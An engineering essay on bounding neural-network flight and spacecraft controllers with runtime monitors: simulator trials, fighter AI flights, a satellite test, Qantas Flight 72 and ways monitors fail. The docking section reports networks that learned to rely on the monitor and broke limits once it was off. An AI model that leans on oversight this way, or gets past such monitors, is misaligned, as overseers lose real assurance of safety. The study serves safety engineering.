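In the four-aircraft case, the networks were safe by themselves but pushed the aircraft far off their routes. Black-Box Simplex overrode the autopilot only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required, so the aircraft flew straighter. With 15 aircraft, the group flew in a pattern similar to a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

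The set-up made safe separations almost certain. The monitor checked its plans with the same equations that then moved the aircraft, so its predictions were exact. It also controlled every aircraft in the group, whereas a real intruder might not follow its commands. In the 15-aircraft run, the closest pair cleared the 1,500-foot limit by half a foot, much less than the usual error in a measured position. That limit leaves plenty of room for such errors before a near miss, but the trial doesn't show how much of that room real aircraft would use.

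Computing time is another obstacle. A quarter turn takes 30 seconds at three degrees per second, the turn rate intended for the strongest advisories. With 15 aircraft, the team's laptop could compute only about 7 seconds ahead, so it probably couldn't have checked these plans in flight.

Mehmood and colleagues report separations for the F-16s but not how often the monitor intervened. In a companion trial with 12 simulated robots crossing a circle, the monitor rejected the primary controller's plan ten times, and all 12 robots reached their targets without breaking the separation limit.

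### Docking controllers trained with and without RTA

A network that trains with RTA switched on may never learn to stay safe by itself, because the RTA always corrects its mistakes. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 controllers in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds for each. Most of the controllers had to dock a simulated spacecraft from 100 to 150 metres away. Like the landing network, they had two hidden layers of 64 units and are just as hard to interpret.

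The RTA enforced a speed limit that fell as the distance shrank, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at the edge of the docking region, 20 metres out. After training, the team tested each network 100 times with the RTA on and 100 times with it off. The table shows the results for docking in two dimensions with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and an RTA that switches controllers at the edge of a precomputed safe set. The percentages of steps are the average number of interventions or violations divided by the average run length.

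| How the network trained | Docked, RTA on | Steps with an intervention | Docked, RTA off | Steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RTA and no penalty | 60% | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| No RTA, with a penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 0.14% | 68% | 0.15% |
| RTA and no penalty | 85% | 69% | 83% | 67% |
| RTA, with a penalty for each intervention | 88% | 0.15% | 89% | 0.18% |
| RTA, learning from the corrected commands | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

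When the team switched the RTA off, the success rate of the network in the third row hardly changed, but the network broke a speed limit on two-thirds of its steps. It had learned to dock while relying on the RTA to enforce the limits. An engineer can't see this reliance in the weights and could easily miss it in a summary of successful missions. To find it, someone has to run the network in a simulator with the RTA off and count the violations.

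A small penalty for each intervention cut the number of interventions by a factor of about 450. It also lengthened the average run from 349 steps to 710, and much of that extra time comes from obeying the speed limit.

Penalising interventions doesn't always prevent dependence on the RTA. With an RTA that simulated the recovery instead of using a precomputed safe set, the penalised networks docked 73 per cent of the time with the RTA on and 46 per cent with it off. Without a penalty, success fell from 92 to 34 per cent. Yet in three dimensions the penalised networks did slightly better without the RTA. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with RTA always risks dependence, and that a network's random starting point partly determines whether it becomes dependent. Summarising this work in 2025, Hobbs and colleagues made the stronger claim that agents will become dependent if interventions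 aren't penalised, but the individual results support the weaker claim.

The last row of the table shows the risk of training a network on the corrected commands. Those networks never docked, and the RTA intervened on almost every step. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the corrections kept the networks from exploring enough to find a better policy.

The most effective approach overall was to train without RTA and penalise violations, which is possible in a simulator because crashes there do no damage. If training has to be safe throughout, for instance on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend RTA with a penalty. They also found that switching was better for training than filtering, because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, so the network is trained on more of the consequences of its own commands.

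These findings depend on the training algorithm. With SAC, another common algorithm, no configuration in the same docking test succeeded more than 6 per cent of the time. The reward had been tuned for PPO, so this is weak evidence about SAC in general.

The study also gives some direct evidence about safety from a simpler task, in which the networks had to keep a pendulum within about 57 degrees of upright and a run ended at once if they failed. All 8,000 test runs with the RTA on lasted the full 200 steps, while PPO networks that had trained on corrected commands lasted an average of only 65 steps with it off. As with the F-16s, though, the RTA used an exact model.

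In docking, the RTA's speed limit was slightly looser than the simulator's. A spacecraft entering the docking region at 0.22 metres per second obeys the RTA's limit, but the simulator counts any speed above 0.2 metres per second there as a crash. This may explain some of the failures with the RTA on.

A network's dependence on runtime assurance (RTA) doesn't invalidate a safety argument that already assumes worst-case behaviour from the network. But it does remove most of the partial credit an engineer could otherwise claim for the network's good behaviour.

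### A taxiing aircraft with a defective network

Collins Aerospace tested a bound on a controller it had deliberately made defective. The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and used Boeing's Deep Taxi autonomy platform. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and the steering relied on that estimate. To create the defects, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon.

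Three monitors estimated the same distance by other means: satellite navigation, conventional image processing that detects the painted line, and inertial sensors. The system used the estimate with the highest confidence. It then predicted where the aircraft would be if it stopped, and commanded it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down first is sensible because halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter, and the network may recover in the meantime. A further monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume after a temporary problem.

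Collins Aerospace reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. It does not say how many runs it made, how often the monitors intervened or how many stops were unnecessary, so the demonstration shows that the design can catch a realistic defect but not how reliably.

Afternoon shadows that mislead the network might also mislead the image-processing monitor, since both use a camera, but they can't affect satellite navigation or inertial sensors. The inertial monitor is useful only for a short time after a good position fix, because a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 18 metres after a minute.

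The Collins team also asked whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. They can in this case, because the monitor needs only a rough position and the aircraft can safely stop. The aircraft that uses the landing network can't rely on stopping as a backup because it has to keep flying.

### Learned controllers on fighters

Fighter programmes have tested learned controllers in much harder conditions but have published little about how they bound the controllers. The table lists what the organisations have disclosed about flights in 2025 and 2026.

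| Aircraft and date | What the learned agent did | Disclosed protection | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen E with Centaur, May and June 2025 | Manoeuvred in long-range air combat and told the pilot when to fire | Safety pilot | Three flights |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Intercepted a crewed jet using infrared data | None described | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
| X-62A, HAVE HOLIDAYS, April 2026 | Flew as a third-party agent alongside other new technology | Safety rules that enforce limits set by users | No figures |
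| F-16 with the VENOM kit, summer 2026 | Controlled the aircraft in flight | Pilot who can switch back to human control | No figures |
| Gripen E with Saab's own agent, announced November 2026 | Controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios | None described | No figures |

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. According to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, its learned controllers began flying close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the aircraft carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing another jet in May 2024.

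The 2026 intercepts were a step forward because the agent worked from a real sensor. Earlier tests had fed the agent simulated target data, but this time an infrared pod tracked a T-38 jet and the agent steered towards it (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). The flights took place in April but became public only in August (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026).

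Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many intercepts the agent attempted, or whether a person or another system had to take over. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 10 per cent. The 2024 Citation II trials are more useful to engineers in this respect because the team published its failures as well as its successes.

The parallel HAVE HOLIDAYS tests addressed external bounds more directly. In EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), the Test Pilot School says it tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users. The school doesn't say what the limits were or whether the agent ever reached them.

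DARPA (2026) describes a kit for the VENOM flights that lets a standard F-16 accept commands from an AI agent without changes to the jet's core software. Pilots stay in the cockpit to watch the agent and can take control with a switch. This arrangement is sensible for a test at altitude, but not for the last seconds of a landing.

Reports of the Centaur flights disagree about who was flying. Helsing (2025), the German company that built Centaur with reinforcement learning, says the agent had full control of the Gripen's manoeuvres and that a safety pilot could take over at any time. Saab (2025), which makes the aircraft, also says Centaur was given control. But Shephard Media, in *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’*, describes a pilot following the agent's commands and says that only the third flight had a real opponent. The difference matters because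 a pilot who carries out the commands can withhold any of them, while a safety pilot has to notice a bad one and step in. The two companies have more direct knowledge of the flights, and Shephard Media may have meant the firing cues, which the pilot did have to act on.

Saab also varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and reports that the team sometimes cut off data from command and control to see how the agent coped. These tests are useful evidence of robustness, though three flights can cover only a few combinations of these conditions.

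In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agent. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports the company's assurance that safety and control are part of development from the start, but mentions no safety pilot or limits. Saab expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. All these aircraft may well have protections that the companies and air forces haven't disclosed, but an outside engineer can't count protections that haven't been described.

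### A learned controller in orbit

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented recent flight, the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, which turns a satellite to point in a chosen direction. The controller flew on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. Its neural network, with three hidden layers of 64 units, read 39 inputs once a second and commanded three reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. The onboard software treated the network as a black box, so the team could upload new weights as a file.

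The team put a "Safety Cage" around it with several limits:

- It capped wheel speed at 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third.
- It capped how quickly the wheels could change speed.
- It shut the controller down at once if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis.
- It ended each experiment after 15 minutes.

The published masses and dimensions of the parts show why the design needs both the wheel-speed caps and the shutdown. If the satellite starts at rest with its wheels stopped, a wheel at its speed cap can turn it at about 12 degrees per second on the first two axes, which is within the limit, so no command from the network can break it. The satellite turns more easily on its third, long axis and could reach about 24 degrees per second, so the shutdown has to enforce the limit there.

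After a shutdown, the satellite does nothing and waits for an operator. This is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on every long side, so it gains power even while tumbling. Few aircraft can recover from a shutdown this easily.

The team had trained the first version of the network without a limit on turning rate, so a large turn might have triggered the shutdown. They then trained it further with a penalty on turning rates above 10 degrees per second, half the shutdown limit. Much the same remedy worked for the docking networks.

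On 17 December 2025 the network made seven turns in one 15-minute session. The last six were identical 120-degree turns, and each time the network took 44 to 96 seconds to bring every axis within one degree of the target and hold it there. The Safety Cage can't have shut the controller down during the session, because an operator would have had to restart it.

The network held the target for 82 to 84 seconds before each new turn in simulation, but for only 24 to 76 seconds in orbit. The real wheels had faults that the simulator lacked. They sometimes did not respond to commands at low speed, and they could take up to 20 seconds to start responding after being switched on. The network handled these faults without retraining, but the spread in its settling times shows that a simulator's performance figures may not hold in orbit.

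Djebko and colleagues measured pointing with the satellite's own gyroscopes and had no accurate outside reference, so the results show how well the network followed its sensors. They also ran the same turns with InnoCube's conventional controller, but its designers hadn't tuned it for high performance, so the comparison doesn't show that learned controllers are better.

### Safety, lost performance and interventions

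A trial tests a bound only when the controller does something dangerous. Successful flights such as the 27 intercepts provide evidence about the agent, but almost none about whether a monitor would have stopped a bad command. The Collins demonstration and the docking study provide better evidence about bounds because their controllers often behaved dangerously, but neither tested a learned controller in flight. For the landing network, the engineer should therefore ask for tests with deliberately bad networks, including some that command full nose-down at the worst moment.

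The effect of bounds on performance varies too much for a single figure to be useful. In the four-aircraft simulation, the bounded system flew straighter routes than the networks did alone. *Learning When to Act* (2026) also found that controllers performed better with RTA in three simulated tasks, where they had to keep a system stable while updating their commands as rarely as possible. Removing the RTA and its penalty shortened the average time between updates by 21 to 46 per cent. The experiment removed both at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

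At the other extreme, an intervention can end the flight. Lazarus and colleagues simulated a six-rotor drone whose recovery controller cut the motors and opened a parachute. They used reinforcement learning to train a monitor simple enough to read, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. If the parachute always keeps the drone inside the area, the best policy is to open it once the chance of leaving exceeds roughly α. With α set to 0.1, the monitor would let the flight continue at a risk of nearly one in ten. It consistently outperformed a hand-designed monitor, but it balanced safety against finishing flights and did not guarantee that the drone would stay inside the area.

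Intervention rates in the simulations range from zero to 100 per cent of steps, so they depend mainly on how the developers trained the controller. A very high rate means that the run time assurance (RTA) system is doing most of the controlling instead of the network. In one version of the pendulum task in *Learning When to Act*, the RTA intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system behaved like a conventional controller.

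Even a low rate of intervention may be too high for the landing network. The docking networks that needed the fewest interventions had about one per attempt, which hardly matters when a spacecraft can slow down and carry on. If the landing network needed one per approach and the recovery was a climb away from the runway, most approaches would end without a landing.

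## Checking where the bound itself can fail

The landing network's bound depends on sensors, a model of the aircraft, a monitor and a recovery controller, and any of them can be wrong. The simulated trials used exact models, so they couldn't reveal most of these faults. A faulty bound can also cause an accident that the network alone would not have caused.

### Hazards nobody listed

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers wrote down. Engineers often look for missing limits by asking what happens when each component fails, but this can miss accidents in which every component works as designed. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers start from the losses people want to avoid and look for commands that could lead to them.

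Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, applied the method to Have Leash, the proposed test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. They worked as follows:

1. They listed five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed test mission.
2. They listed six hazards that could lead to those losses and turned each into a constraint. For example, "the aircraft gets too close to another" became "the aircraft shall keep the minimum separation".
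3. They drew a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback each receives.
4. For each signal, they asked what harm could follow if it came in the wrong situation, didn't come, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough.
5. They wrote a scenario for each harmful case and a requirement to prevent it.

The table gives some of the results for the filter that keeps the wingman clear of the leader and inside the test area.

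| Unsafe action by the filter | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a dangerous command | The aircraft is at an angle of attack the filter wasn't designed for | The filter must work throughout the range that the envelope monitor allows |
| Sends a dangerous command | A position report is wrong | The filter must check its inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and warn the pilot if they are unreasonable |
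| Sends a dangerous command | An operator entered the separation distance in the wrong units | The display must make the units obvious and check the value |
| Sends a command too late | The calculation overran its time slot | The calculation must finish within part of the slot |
| Sends no command | Someone switched the filter off, then on again when the aircraft were already too close | The display must warn the operator before the filter comes back on |

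Few of these causes involve the neural network. Most would be just as dangerous with a conventional autopilot as the primary controller.

The analysis also found that the filter does not account for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the leader. A command could satisfy the filter's separation and airspace limits and still hold the wingman in the jet wash until it loses control. The team made avoiding jet wash a "soft" constraint. Training would encourage the network to stay at least 50 feet from the path the leader had flown in the past minute, and the safety pilot would watch for violations.

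Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early research. Many of the requirements end with the safety pilot taking over or following a contingency plan, and the team says writing those plans is a substantial task. The landing network needs automatic responses instead. STPA can't prove that a list of hazards is complete, but test flights can expose gaps, so a reviewer should look closely at any time a safety pilot took over while the monitor was reporting no problem.

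### Sensor errors and Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft's flight control computers contained no machine learning, and engineers could read their logic in full. They included protections that lower the nose if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets high enough to risk a stall. These protections work like a bound on a human pilot. One of the three units that supply air data had started sending brief false readings two minutes before the dive, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011).

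The computers normally used the average angle from units 1 and 2. If either disagreed with the other units, the computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid. The dive happened as follows:

1. A false reading from unit 1 started the 1.2-second hold, at a value of 2.3 degrees.
2. Another false reading, of 50.6 degrees, was present when the hold ended.
3. The computers averaged it with the 2.3 degrees from unit 2 and got about 26 degrees.
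4. One protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and another added 6.

For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. For most other measurements, the computers used the middle of three values, a method that would have rejected the false reading here. Airbus had chosen to average the angle-of-attack readings because of aerodynamic effects at the sensors' positions.

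Duplicate computers didn't help. Each computer had a second channel that checked its commands, but both channels received the same false angle and applied the same rule. The check detected only a small difference in timing and passed control to other computers with the same flaw. Those computers commanded a second, smaller dive less than three minutes after the first.

Airbus's safety assessment had considered that a false high angle could cause a dive, but not this sequence of readings. During a test flight in 1991, two sensors on one side of an A340 were temporarily wrong, and the original algorithm rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus redesigned the algorithm in response, adding the 1.2-second hold and unintentionally introducing the new flaw.

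The accident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which met the certification target for a hazardous failure. The system had a serious design error despite its good service record and readable code. The readable code did help investigators reproduce the elevator movements and identify the faulty rule afterwards. Airbus removed the hold and added a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings keep jumping.

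The protections were much less dangerous near the ground. One of them didn't operate at approach speeds. Below 500 feet, the other acted only if the high angle lasted two seconds, which gave the computers time to reject a unit whose false reading lasted more than one second. The landing network's monitor can't wait two seconds, because that is a quarter of the time between 30 metres and touchdown. It needs sensors reliable enough for it to act on their readings almost at once.

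A sensor error can also stop a bound from acting when it should. If the network and the monitor share a height sensor that reads 10 metres too high, the network may fly the aircraft into the ground while the monitor calculates ample clearance. Testers can check for this by feeding the same false reading to both. The usual remedy is to install several sensors and vote on their readings. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) adds sensor noise, sensor failures, triple redundancy and voting to an open-source benchmark controller so that engineers can examine how they affect its safety requirements. But voting fails when two sensors are wrong together, as on the 1991 test flight. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail in the same way.

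Deliberate interference is harder to handle. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile-phone networks, argues that existing guarantees assume the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random. If the error is random, engineers can measure how often the monitor misses a problem and calculate the overall risk. But an attacker can make two different situations produce identical measurements, so that no monitor relying on those measurements can tell them apart. A miss rate measured in ordinary flights does not account for such an attack.

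### Wrong models and late detection

A proof about a bound may be correct and still not apply to the real aircraft. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the logic for switching a drone away from a black-box controller. Their argument has the same structure as the one for the landing network, so it also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft.

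In one example, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. Suppose the follower is at most 10 metres per second faster than the leader and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 10 metres while the follower brakes to the leader's speed. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the gap can shrink by another 2 metres before braking starts, so the monitor has to trigger braking 12 metres before the minimum distance is reached. If the real drone can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 14.5 metres and ends up 2.5 metres too close, even though every step of the proof is correct.

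The monitor can detect some model errors by comparing each prediction with what the aircraft does next. A growing difference might indicate ice, damage or a misjudged load. The monitor could then widen its margins or end the network's control early. The comparison works only for manoeuvres the aircraft has recently flown, so test pilots also need to measure the aircraft's response to the violent commands that a faulty network might send.

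Late detection can be just as dangerous. Slagel and colleagues found that the proof for the two drones required an upper limit on the time between checks. The developer then has to show that the onboard computer meets that limit even when it is busiest, and that drift between two clocks doesn't cause the monitor to act on old data. The team acknowledges that its work doesn't address the many difficulties of using run-time assurance in industrial systems.

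### No safe command or manoeuvre left

A safety filter can fail because its limits contradict each other. Suppose a drone is 4 metres from a wall, and its filter lets it approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second for each metre of distance, which is 2 metres per second here. Another drone is 4 metres behind it, flying towards the wall at 5 metres per second. Under the same rule, the gap between the drones may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, so the first drone has to move towards the wall at at least 3 metres per second. No speed satisfies both limits, although each is reasonable by itself.

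In tests, a conflict between limits shows up as a calculation that returns no answer. Designers can check combinations of limits in advance and keep the drone out of states where they conflict. They can also rank the limits, so that the filter lets the drone leave its permitted area rather than risk a collision, or they can hand control to a recovery controller that can move the drone sideways. Have Leash would alert the safety pilot, which only helps if the pilot still has a safe maneuver available.

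A switching system can also fail when its monitor triggers correctly but the recovery isn't good enough. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 failed runs with randomised faults. The fallback controller activated in all 30 but was insufficient, and 21 of the failures involved dense traffic. Better detection alone might not have prevented these failures unless it had come much earlier.

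An aircraft has less room for such failures during the flare, when the pilot or autopilot raises the nose just before touchdown to soften the landing. At 3 metres, the landing jet is about 0.8 seconds from the runway even at its approach sink rate. If the recovery takes half a second to start, the jet falls nearly 2 metres first. It is also slow and its engines are near idle, so it may hit the runway before it can climb. The developer could tighten the limits on the network's elevator commands as the aircraft descends, so that the network can't create an emergency too late to fix, but tighter limits would make it harder for the network to correct for a gust.

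After damage such as a jammed tail surface, the recovery controller may be unable to fly the aircraft even though an adaptive network might still be able to. The monitor could then take control away from the only controller that works. Engineers should therefore test the recovery controller with each foreseeable fault and work out a separate safe set for each one. If the recovery controller can't fly the aircraft with a particular fault, leaving the network in control may be the better choice, but the safety argument no longer covers that flight.

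### Repeated switching and conflicting monitors

Reviewers can detect rapid switching between the network and the recovery controller by counting switches in the test records. In one example from Slagel and colleagues, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft and returns to its black-box controller only after that aircraft is a set distance behind it. This condition lets the researchers prove that the drone stays safe and that the recovery can lead back to normal control.

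Designers could also cap the number of switches per minute, but a simple cap might block a recovery the aircraft needs. It is safer to delay the switch back to the network and leave the switch to the recovery controller unrestricted.

Monitors can also interfere with each other. In Have Leash, the filter might command a hard turn to avoid the leader. If the turn exceeds the envelope monitor's limits, that monitor disconnects the filter and the network, and the safety pilot has to take over in the middle of the avoidance maneuver. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to stay within the envelope monitor's limits, but they leave open how much margin it needs. On Flight 72, two protections responded to the same false angle-of-attack data, and their commands added up. A reviewer should test all the monitors together, with a clear order of priority, even if each has passed its own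 tests.

### Missed and needless interventions

A monitor that triggers early prevents more accidents but also interrupts more safe flights. Suppose one landing in 10,000 becomes dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous landings and interrupts 1 per cent of safe ones. In 10,000 landings it will make about one necessary intervention and 100 needless ones.

Each check must be even more accurate. If the monitor makes 800 checks in the last eight seconds of a landing and may interrupt no more than 1 per cent of safe landings, it can give a false alarm on only about one check in 80,000. Designers can reduce false interruptions by making the monitor wait for several alarms in a row before it intervenes. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, three false alarms in a row happen about once in a million tries, and waiting for them adds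 only 0.02 seconds. But a sensor fault that lasts half a second would affect all three checks, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

Needless interventions can cause harm, as the dives on Flight 72 did, so the bound should not trigger whenever there is doubt. The developer has to compare the harm from needless and missed interventions at each stage of flight. An unnecessary climb at 100 metres is a nuisance, but an unnecessary nose-down command at 10 metres could be fatal.

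Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to set this balance for a simulated drone that had a parachute as its recovery system. The simulated wind pushed an unprotected drone out of its permitted area in about a quarter of flights. The hand-designed monitor opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the boundary. The learned monitor also used the drone's velocity and the wind, so it could treat a drone flying along the boundary differently from one heading straight for it.

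The parachute made training difficult because the drone couldn't undo opening it. Reinforcement learning usually tries random actions to find out what works. If 1 per cent of decisions were random and half of those opened the parachute, fewer than one flight in 100 would get through 1,000 decisions without opening it, leaving hardly any completed missions to learn from. The team solved this by starting training from flights that used the hand-designed monitor.

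The monitor that guards against the unverified controller was also trained, which may seem odd. For this reason, the team rejected a deep neural network and used a weighted sum of nine features for each of the two choices, giving 18 weights. An engineer can work out exactly when this monitor will trigger but can't trace any weight's value to a requirement, so the monitor is closer to a grey box than a white one.

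The learned monitor was also trained with one autopilot, one mission and one pattern of winds. A different autopilot might be more or less likely to correct a drift towards the boundary, so the developer would have to check the monitor again after replacing the autopilot. Avoiding that recheck is one of the main advantages of a bound that ignores the controller. A developer could keep most of that advantage by letting the learned monitor trigger early and keeping a fixed, proven limit as a backup. The monitor could then intervene needlessly, but it couldn't delay a necessary intervention.

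### When the controller relies on a camera

A monitor can check whether an aircraft is too low by comparing its height with a minimum value. It is much harder to write a rule that checks whether a network has interpreted an image correctly, because no simple limit on pixel brightness can distinguish a runway from a similar-looking road.

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied a simulated uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller steers. The monitor checks for signs of trouble:

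- The image is too dark, too bright or too blurred.
- Dirt on the lens blocks an important part of the picture.
- The network's estimate jumps suddenly or stays frozen.
- The aircraft is in a position that the training data didn't cover.
- The time is outside the hours of 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m.

The last check is on the time of day because the network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow on the runway caused it to make errors. Checking the time is a crude substitute for checking the shadow, which also changes with the season and the weather.

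The monitor can switch between two networks. One performs better overall but is more sensitive to dirt in certain parts of the image, so the monitor uses the other when dirt appears there. The monitor tolerates short violations of most of its rules to avoid too many false alarms. One rule allows the aircraft to be right of the centreline and pointing further right for up to 10 seconds. At 5 metres per second and a heading error of 2 degrees, the aircraft would drift another 1.7 metres in that time, which is probably acceptable on a wide runway but not on a narrow taxiway.

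Out-of-distribution monitors check for unfamiliar inputs. They can warn that the evidence from training and testing may no longer apply, which a limit on height or speed can't do. But a network can still estimate correctly from an unfamiliar input or make an error on a familiar one, so engineers should measure how many of the network's errors the monitor catches, as well as how many unusual inputs it flags.

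Some of these checks also depend on the network they check. If the monitor uses the network's own position estimate to judge whether the aircraft is in a familiar place, a wrong estimate can make an unfamiliar place look familiar. He and Schumann add satellite navigation to improve the monitor, but they don't treat its measurements as verified. For the landing network, the best protection would be an independent, assured measurement of height and position. The monitor could then go back to comparing measurements with limits, and the out-of-distribution check would give an earlier warning.

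### Checking the monitor's code

A well-chosen rule can still fail if the monitor's software implements it incorrectly. NASA engineers can write monitors in Copilot, a language that describes how values should change over time. A compiler then translates the description into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks each translation.

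The tool proves that the description and the C code start in matching states and that each step keeps them matched. Both therefore raise the same alarms for the same inputs, however long the flight lasts. The tool found several errors in Copilot itself. One involved a function that returns the sign of a number. For an input of zero, the description gave 0 but the C code gave 1, so a monitor using it on vertical speed could have treated level flight as a climb.

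The tool verified monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite navigation signal. The main proof for another monitor, which checks whether two aircraft are too close, took less than a second.

A reviewer should record the proof's limits. The proof assumes that the compiler correctly translates the C code into machine instructions and that the code responding to an alarm doesn't corrupt the monitor's memory. For decimal arithmetic, it shows that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding errors are small enough.

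Most importantly, checking code against a formal description can't show that the description is right. Airbus had written the A330's functional requirements in a formal graphical language and generated much of the software from them automatically. On Flight 72 the computers did what their design specified, so the code would have passed a check against that design. Engineers need to test the rule itself with difficult inputs, especially when the system changes modes, as it did at the end of the 1.2-second hold.

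### Whether bounding discourages understanding

Critics could argue that bounding gives developers a reason to leave the controller opaque, because a company may see little point in paying for verification or explanations if the network can fly without anyone understanding it. The bound can also hide a network's decline, because the aircraft still lands safely as long as the monitor keeps correcting the network. Training a network with a filter can make it depend on the filter's corrections.

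The A330's history gives some support to this worry. In September 2006, two years before the accident, the same air data unit on the same aircraft produced false readings for 30 minutes. The fault did not affect the flight path, the crew switched the unit off, and maintenance staff found no further problem. The ATSB concluded that there was good reason not to investigate further at the time, since equipment faults are common and the backups had worked. But because the backups worked, an important warning looked routine.

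The main reply is that a bound lets engineers gather evidence they couldn't safely get otherwise. Have Leash would begin with a simulated leader, so that the wingman couldn't collide with it, and would test the filter with both scripted commands and the network. An earlier flight test of an automatic formation controller, in 2015, left the safety pilot in charge and only recorded when the collision avoidance system would have acted. Developers can use such records to find weaknesses in both the controller and the monitor before giving either more authority.

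This reply is convincing only if someone studies the records. The approving engineer could require the developer to explain every intervention, report how the intervention rate changes after retraining, and keep the network out of new conditions until the explanations are satisfactory. Bounded flights would then give the developer a reason to understand the network, because unexplained interventions would delay its wider use.
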